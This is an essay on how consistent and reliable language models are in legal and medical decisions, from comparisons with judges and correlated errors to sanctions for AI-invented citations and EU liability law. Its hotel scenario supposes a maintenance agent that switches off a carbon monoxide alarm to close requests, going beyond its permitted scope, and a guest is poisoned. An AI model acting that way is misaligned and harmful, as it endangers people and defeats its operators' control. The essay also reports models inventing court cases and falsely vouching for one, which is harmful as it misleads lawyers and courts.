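Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare leading language models to James Shull, a judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The Virginia Supreme Court permanently removed him in 2007. The researchers took 500 federal appeals in which a panel of three judges had split two to one, changed the names, and used a model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. Then they asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question,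 with the temperature at 0. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent.

These figures sound worse than they are, because a single odd answer in 20 was enough to count against a model, and the questions were ones on which experienced judges had disagreed. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models gave the same arguments different weight from one run to the next, much as the judges on the panel had differed from one another. The models' accuracy is more worrying. The three models matched the courts' decisions between 46 and 54 percent of the time, and making their answers repeatable would have changed those rates little.

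Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones can still vary a good deal on medical cases. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports a test in which each model answered 54 clinical cases three times, with each answer scored out of 15. GPT-5.1's scores for the same case had an average standard deviation of 2.69 points, compared with 1.36 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 1.1 for the remaining models. The researchers considered a difference of at least 1.5 points clinically important, and GPT-5.1's scores on one case differed by 11. Its average score was in the middle of the field, so a hospital that compared only averages would have missed this variation. Even the steadiest models were inconsistent on some high-stakes cases.

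Older studies of cancer care found an even wider range. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on decisions that specialists normally make together in a meeting, cites one study in which only 32 percent of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when researchers repeated the query. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The studies covered different cancers and asked different questions, so the models alone don't explain the difference. Still, results this varied make it hard to defend a general claim that AI is more or less repeatable than a doctor. Doctors' consistency also depends on the task. The pathologists who reread their own biopsies agreed with their earlier readings far more often on invasive cancers than on atypia.

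### Judges and models on the same case

The best direct comparisons come from the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran, who gave language models the same materials that other scholars had given to American federal judges.

In the first experiment, 31 judges had to uphold or reverse an army chief's conviction for war crimes. Each judge saw a precedent that favoured either conviction or reversal. The defendant was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal, which should have made no legal difference. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

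When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 percent of the judges did. Across the whole experiment, sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had no significant effect on them. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o, and both it and 91 law students who had taken the same test responded more to precedent than the judges did. Three of the judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did. However, GPT-4o followed precedent only loosely, since switching to the precedent for reversal lowered its rate of upholding the conviction by only about 22 percentage points.

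In the second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared several models with 61 federal judges on a more ordinary dispute. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and the judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas caps her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. In half of the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other half, the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard points to the state where both people lived.

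| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 answered correctly in all 200 runs at a temperature of 1, which OpenAI does not let users lower. On this evidence, the best models were more consistent and more correct than the judges.

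The word "correct" needs some care, because Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. A judge who picked the other state may have been using discretion that the law gave her. Removing South Dakota from the comparison narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Averaged over the four Wyoming versions, the judges followed the firm rule about 77 percent of the time. They had only 50 minutes, with no clerks or colleagues to consult. Some also seem to have disliked the cap, since 69 percent chose uncapped Nebraska law, when the law called for it in 54 percent of their cases. A legal realist, who thinks judges do and should look past the rules to the result, may consider that good judging.

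GPT-4.1's 50 percent is about the same as the judges' 52 percent, but the errors follow a different pattern. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' shared home state every time, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. The judges' mistakes were spread across both states.

The 200 runs of one model are also hard to compare with the answers of 61 judges. Posner and Saran point out that judges differ because of their experience and how they respond to the case, whereas runs of one model differ purely by chance. Running GPT-5 200 times is like asking one judge 200 times, so it measures occasion noise, the variation within a single decision-maker. The judges' figure also includes differences between people, which accounted for much of the spread in the 1974 sentencing study. Nobody asked the same judge twice, so the experiment cannot show how consistent each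 judge was.

A litigant may reasonably not care which kind of noise affects the case. If every court used GPT-5, the outcome of this dispute would no longer depend on chance. Some of that chance would return if each court chose its own model, because a plaintiff in Wyoming would do much better or worse with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-5.

Posner does not conclude that models should replace judges. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This argument for accountability would apply even to a model that never varied.

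### Rewording and irrelevant details

Making the defendant sympathetic tests stability because it should not change the answer. In the accident case, every model passed this test, and so did the judges, although judges had failed a similar one in the war crimes case. Posner and Saran also told GPT-5 that it was part of an experiment and that it should consider sympathy directly, but it still followed the law every time.

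GPT-4o was less robust. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, its decisions still did not depend on the defendant's character, but they stopped depending on precedent, a result few lawyers would have expected from that instruction.

Models' answers seem to be particularly unstable when the question is about the meaning of words. According to the University of Chicago Law School, an American appeals judge once asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer turned out not to matter to the case. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on such questions and found their answers unstable. In a separate study cited by Posner and Saran, Waldon and colleagues (2025) found that slight changes in wording often produced markedly different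 answers to legal questions. A judge who asks only once cannot tell from the fluent reply whether another phrasing would have reversed it.

Some of the instability in models' answers resembles that of people. In one experiment, legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a sentence, and those who rolled higher numbers tended to choose longer sentences. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts the idea for a decision model called Jev by adding a line with the total of two dice before a fixed shoplifting case. Higher totals also shifted Jev towards longer sentences, even though it was accurate and consistent on another kind of task, choosing correctly in all 500 attempts at each of nine short puzzles designed to tempt people into an intuitive wrong answer.

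People and models can share a weakness, which gives the critics some support. But a court can keep dice totals out of a model's input, and testers can run the same case with every total from 2 to 12 to see whether the total changes the output. They can't do this with a judge, because she would notice that she was hearing the same case eleven times.

### When the same error happens everywhere

A system's error rate is only part of its risk. Suppose the dosing model has a 2 percent chance of making a harmful recommendation for each of 1,000 patients. The expected number of harmed patients is 20, regardless of how the errors are related.

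If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The hospital would usually have between 11 and 29 harmed patients, and the chance of more than 40 is below 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that all the harm comes from a single fault, which has a 2 percent chance of occurring and would harm all 1,000 patients. The expected number harmed is still 20, but the standard deviation is now 140.

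Most real systems fall between these extremes. If the errors for any two patients have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of patients and *p* the error rate. With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 14.7. A weak link between errors matters a great deal when one model serves many people, and the same arithmetic applies to a fleet of driverless cars that run the same software.

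A shared fault also weakens the evidence from testing. The dosing model's safety case relied on tests on 3,000 past patients, none of which produced a dangerous recommendation. Those tests would catch a fault that was already present and affected everyone, but they are much weaker evidence about a fault introduced by the next update, because they all used one version of the software. An insurer that can plan for about 20 claims a year may also be unable to pay 1,000 at once. But a fault that harms 1,000 people at once is easier to notice than scattered mistakes, and the manufacturer can correct it everywhere with one repair.

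People's errors aren't fully independent either. Medical schools teach the same textbooks, and the judges in the accident case shared a tendency to decide against the damages cap. But the errors of two copies of a model can be much more closely related, because the copies are far more alike than two graduates of the same school.

### Whether a second model helps

Comparing answers from several models is a limited remedy, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so as models improve, the remaining errors may be fewer but shared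 by many models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about one country's law. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

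Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accepted 10 percent of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same 1 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that figure rises to 4.2 percent. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 3.3 percent.

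Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and the other for pairs from different families. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity. Choosing models from different families reduced actual false agreement from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one kind of probe but raised it slightly with another. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a more independent checker can be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

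The finding affects the hospital's safety case, in which the hospital multiplied the model's error rate by the chance that a pharmacist would miss the error. This is valid only if pharmacists catch the model's real errors at least as often as they catch others. If the hospital replaced the pharmacist with a second model, it could badly underestimate the risk.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2 percent. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent, and some of the problems may have been very hard. But voting can't produce the right answer to a question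 that every model gets wrong, and comparing models two at a time doesn't reliably show how many such questions there are.

In the 500 split appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the questions on which one model's answers varied from run to run were mostly not the ones on which the other models' answers varied. The models still agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, far more often than any of them agreed with the courts. Checking against a second model may therefore be better at exposing chance variation than a mistake both models have learned.

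### Exams and practice

If models varied the way people do, one could test them the way professions test people. A medical exam covers only a small sample of possible questions, but examiners infer a good deal from a pass because they know roughly which abilities go together in people. The candidate will also work under supervision for years. The US Food and Drug Administration's idea of testing medical AI the way clinicians are tested depends partly on whether a similar inference works for models.

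There is some evidence that language models can answer consistently. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, which ranks models by their accuracy on legal tasks, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6 percent, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 87 percent, also decided every version of the accident case correctly from a full file of facts, briefs and precedents, a task closer to a judge's work than a typical exam question. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reports that both models were reasonably consistent across three sittings of a professional exam for medical laboratory staff, with agreement above 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

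But a steady score can hide changes in a model's answers. *Performance of large language models* describes five attempts at the same 335 questions on radiation and cancer biology. GPT-3.5 scored between 60 and 62 percent each time, while changing between 21 and 33 percent of its answers from one attempt to the next. Its gains on some questions offset its losses on others, but that doesn't help a patient whose case resembles one of the changed questions. GPT-3.5 is old, but the problem persists in GPT-5.1, which had an ordinary average and large swings on clinical cases.

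Multiple-choice exams can also overstate how well a model would do at work like medical diagnosis, where doctors have no short list of answers to choose from. When Chen removed the answer options from graduate-level science questions, every model in the pool failed on the same 12.7 percent of them. Shared failures were much less common when the models could choose from a list.

Real cases also don't arrive with all the relevant facts. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found that studies using unstructured case notes often reported lower accuracy, because the models failed to detect that critical information was missing. Exam questions normally supply everything a candidate needs, so they barely test the skill of noticing that a kidney test is absent and asking for it before recommending a dose. Human candidates can be bad at this too, but they usually practise it on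 a ward, supervised by a senior doctor, before they can prescribe alone.

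## Lawyers sanctioned for citations that AI invented

Courts already do much of what the critics of predictability rules recommend. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with judges' names and quotations, and some lawyers cite them in filings without checking. Judges who catch this punish the person who signed the document rather than demanding more predictable models. Newer proposals also make lawyers responsible for checking. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists, and that Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations and quotations.

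### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a document that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had researched and written it, but Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style and did not look up any of the cases.

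The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), describes what followed. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers named seven decisions they could not find. The court couldn't find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce them. He filed excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without success. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, but its answer that the case "does indeed exist" was no evidence, because the same model had made the error.

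The lawyers had breached Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a court filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This standard resembles negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. But the court had raised the matter without a request from Avianca, so Castel had to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it in LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry and in Schwartz's silence about the case he couldn't find.

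Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that things would have looked quite different if these two had owned up promptly.

### Rising penalties

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. According to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from the legal data company Vaquill, lawyers must understand a tool's risks or consult someone who does, and must carefully review what they file. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task.

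A lawyer can't match the checking to the tool without knowing roughly how often the tool fails. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured this by giving eight ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and a 74 percent chance at the higher. The test does not cover the models of 2026, but a model's error rate would have to be well below 1 percent before a lawyer could sensibly skip the check.

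In June 2025 the English High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five fake cases. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings. A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

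The heaviest American penalty so far came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. The court charged $500 for each case and $1,000 for each quotation, a total of $15,500, at rates from Oregon's court of appeals. It then added $94,704 for the other side's legal fees, reasoning that a lawyer who knows the price might decide that leaving research to a chatbot is worth the risk. The fixed charges alone may indeed be too small to deter lawyers. If courts caught one invented case in ten, a $500 charge would cost the lawyer an average of $50 per invented case, about as much as ten minutes' work at $300 an hour.

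The court also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently, and the plaintiffs have appealed. One lawyer owed most of the money and had still not paid the $15,500 by June 2026. The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in 2026, which ComplexDiscovery describes as the largest such fine by a federal appeals court. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, largely because they had not been candid about what went wrong.

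These are outliers among the 587 American cases involving lawyers that Vaquill counted in the main public database by October 2026. Only 158 of those cases had a recorded payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. A professional sanction was recorded in 116 cases.

### What the database counts

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains that database. It held 2,184 cases from around the world on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The total was 1,455 in mid-May, so he added about five cases a day in between.

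An entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented. Some entries record only a warning. The list omits filings that nobody caught and many that were caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal databases.

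The count also doesn't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, and nobody knows that share. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings and gets a tiny rate. But Clio concedes that this total includes all the filings prepared without AI.

### Have the sanctions worked?

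By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. This looks like failure, but the number of recorded cases is a product of several things:

cases = *N* × *a* × *f* × *d*

*N* is the number of filings, *a* is the share that lawyers draft with AI, *f* is the share of AI-drafted filings that still contain an invented citation when the lawyer files them, and *d* is the share of filings with invented citations that end up in the database. Sanctions are meant to reduce *f*.

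Cases rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Suppose the number of filings stayed the same while AI use tripled. Then *f* did not change if detection improved fivefold, but it rose to about two and a half times its earlier level if detection only doubled. The database is consistent with both possibilities. Even a fall in *f* would not prove that sanctions worked, since a better model can lower it without any lawyer becoming more careful.

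A random audit would help most. Courts could sample filings from each year and check every citation by the same method, so that changes in detection wouldn't distort the comparison. The sample should include briefs from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. Liu and colleagues' citation-checking software found several in old briefs to state supreme courts.

Researchers would also need to know how many filings involve AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used software to flag text that AI probably wrote in federal complaints by people who represent themselves. Excluding standard court forms, flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for unflagged ones from the same period. A similar study of lawyers' briefs would supply *a* and show whether AI gives courts more citations to check. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?*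 (2026), from the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, describes another proposal, by Oliver Roberts, to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would improve the count of known cases but would not measure the undetected ones.

Some invented citations surely go undetected. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which about half of the cases cited in a brief did not exist or carried the wrong court's name. The judges found the errors themselves and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed them.

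Nobody can yet say whether sanctions have made lawyers more careful, but they clearly haven't ended the problem. Pfefferkorn looked at 114 American cases up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer. Sanctions may have limited effect on these lawyers, because many are short of time and support, and larger fines don't address either shortage.

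### Why courts can leave the model alone

The regime is workable mainly because a licensed person can check the model's output before it reaches the court. LoDuca could have caught every fake case in *Mata* by looking it up. The court knew whom to punish, and a bar authority can take away a lawyer's livelihood. The court therefore has little reason to care whether the model gives the same answer twice.

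The output is also easy to check before filing, because free websites show whether a case exists. But this advantage is shrinking. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. Demir cites a tracker with 2,203 matters, 933 of which involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. A lawyer has to read the decision to catch that kind of error.

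Software can do some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and gave a checking agent based on GPT-5 access to legal databases. It caught 84 percent of the errors overall but only 53 percent of the wrong page references, and judging by its scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Demir tested models on passages from which the correct legal holding was missing. Ordinary language models chose a wrong one 38 to 86 percent of the time instead of saying that none fitted. The best model's wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted its answers only if a second, differently designed model agreed, but this left more questions for a person to review.

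Finally, courts can usually undo the harm. A judge can disregard the fake case, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs and decide the dispute on real law. Charlotin told AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But this depends on someone noticing before the decision becomes final, and some remedies do harm of their own. Dismissing a claim punishes the client, who may have had nothing to do with the research. (In *Couvrette* the judge thought the client had probably used the AI herself.)

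### When no professional checks the output

Most of the American entries, 885 of 1,492, involve people representing themselves. Rule 11 applies to them too, and a court can fine them or dismiss their claims, but they have no law licence to lose. They often don't know that a chatbot can invent cases, and few can afford the databases that lawyers use. The opposing lawyer, the court's clerks and the judge then have to check the citations, although none of them chose the tool.

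Outside court, even those people are missing. A tenant might ask a chatbot whether she has to leave her flat, receive an invented rule and move out. No opponent would check the rule, and she might never learn that it was false. The chatbot's supplier is the obvious party to hold responsible, and European law has begun to address when a supplier should pay.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, rather than the products themselves. Engineers would complete standard training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical guidelines. Professional tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and could end an engineer's career for malpractice.

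Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools built for COVID-19 within months. Later studies found that developers had made basic errors in training and testing them, and that none were ready for patients, although hospitals were already using them. Under her proposal, such errors would be malpractice. Licensed engineers would also have a reason to refuse an employer's order to release a product too early, since their own livelihoods would be at stake.

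Bryan Choi, who has considered holding software engineers to a professional standard in lawsuits, doubts that it suits AI engineers, because their field is young and its members don't agree on standards. This is a serious objection, because malpractice law compares what a practitioner did with what competent colleagues would have done, and without an agreed practice a tribunal has little to compare the practitioner's conduct with. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is the reason to create a profession, which would force the field to settle its standards.

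Her reply is persuasive for the COVID-19 tools, whose faults were basic enough for outside reviewers to identify without a professional code. It is weaker for a general chatbot, where experts still disagree about how much testing is enough. LoDuca could have read every case he cited, but no engineer can read every answer a model will give after its release. A tribunal would have to judge the engineer on what she knew before release, including how often the model had failed in tests and whether those tests resembled its actual use. A licensing scheme for engineers would therefore need its own standards for known failure rates.

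## European law: a duty of consistent performance and liability for defects

The European Union regulates both the consistency of AI systems and the harm they cause, which critics of predictability rules treat as alternative targets. Its AI Act of 2024 requires certain AI systems to perform consistently, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, and from 9 December 2026 it treats software as a product. The two laws cover different systems and different harms, so an AI system can fall under both, one or neither.

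### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Article 15, set out in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from users or other systems. If it keeps learning after release, developers must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

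Article 15 requires a consistent level of accuracy, which can hold steady while single answers vary, so very little of this concerns repeatability. Suppose the supplier of the dosing model declares 5 unacceptable doses per 1,000. The model performs consistently if that rate holds month after month, even if its recommendation for one patient moves between 4.9 and 5.1 mg from run to run. A second model that always gives the same dose for the same record doesn't perform consistently if its rate rises to 20 per 1,000 as the hospital's patients get older. Article 15 therefore mostly requires a known failure rate that holds over time, and the resilience clause adds some stability.

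A better complaint about Article 15 is that it is vague. It contains no numbers, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say earlier researchers had largely neglected. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that the law will presume that developers who follow the standards comply with the Act. The people who write the standards will therefore in effect decide how much variation is too much. Reed and colleagues also worry that detailed process rules turn compliance into a checklist, which improves safety only if the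 legislators guessed the right processes.

The standards are late, which is partly why Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 15 ever applying to it.

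The same amendments added a ban that comes closer to requiring bounded behaviour. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that is meant to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A single image that nobody could get the system to produce again would probably fall outside the ban.

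### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The old law still governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The new one exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

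A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it and the effect of any ability to keep learning. The directive also has recitals, which help courts interpret its articles. Under the version that the Council of the European Union (2024) published before adoption, a substantial change through an update or an AI system's continuous learning creates a new product in law, so an old program can come under the new rules. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not make an unsafe system safe.

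Another recital lets a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The drafters cite life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that need especially high safety. If courts apply the idea to software, whose copies are identical, an error shared across copies could lead to liability to many patients at once, because one patient's proof would help everyone else with the same claim.

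The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

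But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. A tenant who gave up her flat because a chatbot invented a housing rule could not claim for the loss of the flat alone, and a job applicant could not claim just for being rejected by an erratic hiring tool. The AI Act regulates hiring tools, but it doesn't give the applicant compensation either.

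A third law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for carelessness. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission abandoned the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), and formally withdrew it in October 2025. Claims based on fault therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

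### One silenced alarm under three sets of rules

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to handle maintenance requests. A developer trained the underlying model, and a software firm turned it into a product for hotels. The hotel tells the agent to reduce the number of open requests. The carbon monoxide alarm in one room keeps reporting a fault, and each report opens a new request. The agent has access to the building's control system because it sometimes adjusts the heating. It switches the alarm off and closes the requests. That night a boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and a guest is badly poisoned.

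In negligence, the guest has to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The hotel may answer that it bought a well-reviewed product, watched it closely for a month and had no reason to think a program for maintenance requests would touch the alarms. The software firm may point out that it tested the agent on 3,000 requests without seeing anything like this. If the agent does such a thing once in 100,000 requests, the chance that *n* tests reveal it is

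1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

which is only 3 percent for 3,000 tests. If a court accepts both answers, the guest gets nothing, because nobody was careless about something that nobody could foresee. The agent's unpredictability has become a defence.

The court might, however, describe the harm more broadly. Few people would have predicted that the agent would silence an alarm to close a request, but a firm that connects an agent to a building's controls can easily foresee that it might switch off something important. Negligence law has no formula for how broadly to describe a harm, and the outcome of a case involving an AI agent may depend on which description the court chooses.

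Under the Product Liability Directive, the guest can claim against the software firm and, if the model itself was defective, against its developer, however careful they were. People have a right to expect that a maintenance program will leave a carbon monoxide alarm on. The guest would not have to explain how the model works, and the firm could not reduce her compensation by blaming the hotel.

The firm does have one defence that resembles foreseeability. It escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau's *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* discusses this defence as it appeared in the 2022 draft. It is much harder to use than a plea of reasonable care, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what a sensible firm would have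 looked for. Running 300,000 simulated requests raises the chance of seeing the fault to 95 percent, so the firm would struggle to prove that the fault could not have been discovered.

The recitals also weigh against the firm, because the text from the Council of the European Union says that a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm. But a recital can't override a defence written into an article. Courts will have to decide whether the defect is this particular act or the agent's general tendency to find unwanted shortcuts, which researchers already know about. Member states can also remove the defence by keeping existing national rules or adopting new ones for specific products in the public interest.

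The agent would probably not count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it was meant to do office work. Under the 2026 amendments, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and software meant purely for service efficiency doesn't qualify. If Article 15's duty of consistent performance did apply and the firm had breached it, a court could presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive because of the breach, which could help an injured person win compensation.

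The simplest prevention would have been a few lines of code restricting the agent to adjusting the heating. A developer can write such a limit without foreseeing a particular failure, which is a strong argument for bounded behaviour in systems whose failures are hard to imagine.

### Whose foresight counts

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to close the gap in negligence law. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, starts by observing that ordinary people are bad at anticipating AI errors. They predict each other's behaviour fairly well because they have similar bodies, upbringings and cultures, and they wrongly extend those expectations to a machine that writes like a person. One of her examples is an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow behind them. Developers could learn far more about how their systems behave, but they have little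 incentive to do so.

Rane argues that developers should at least expect AI to behave in unexpected ways. She proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not be used in decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of the system's behaviour, having outsiders test it on a representative sample of its actual uses, and letting them verify the data and code. Each new use would need its own review. In the hotel case, the software firm would have to show that someone had tested the agent with access to a building's controls, which amounts to requiring something close to a known failure rate.

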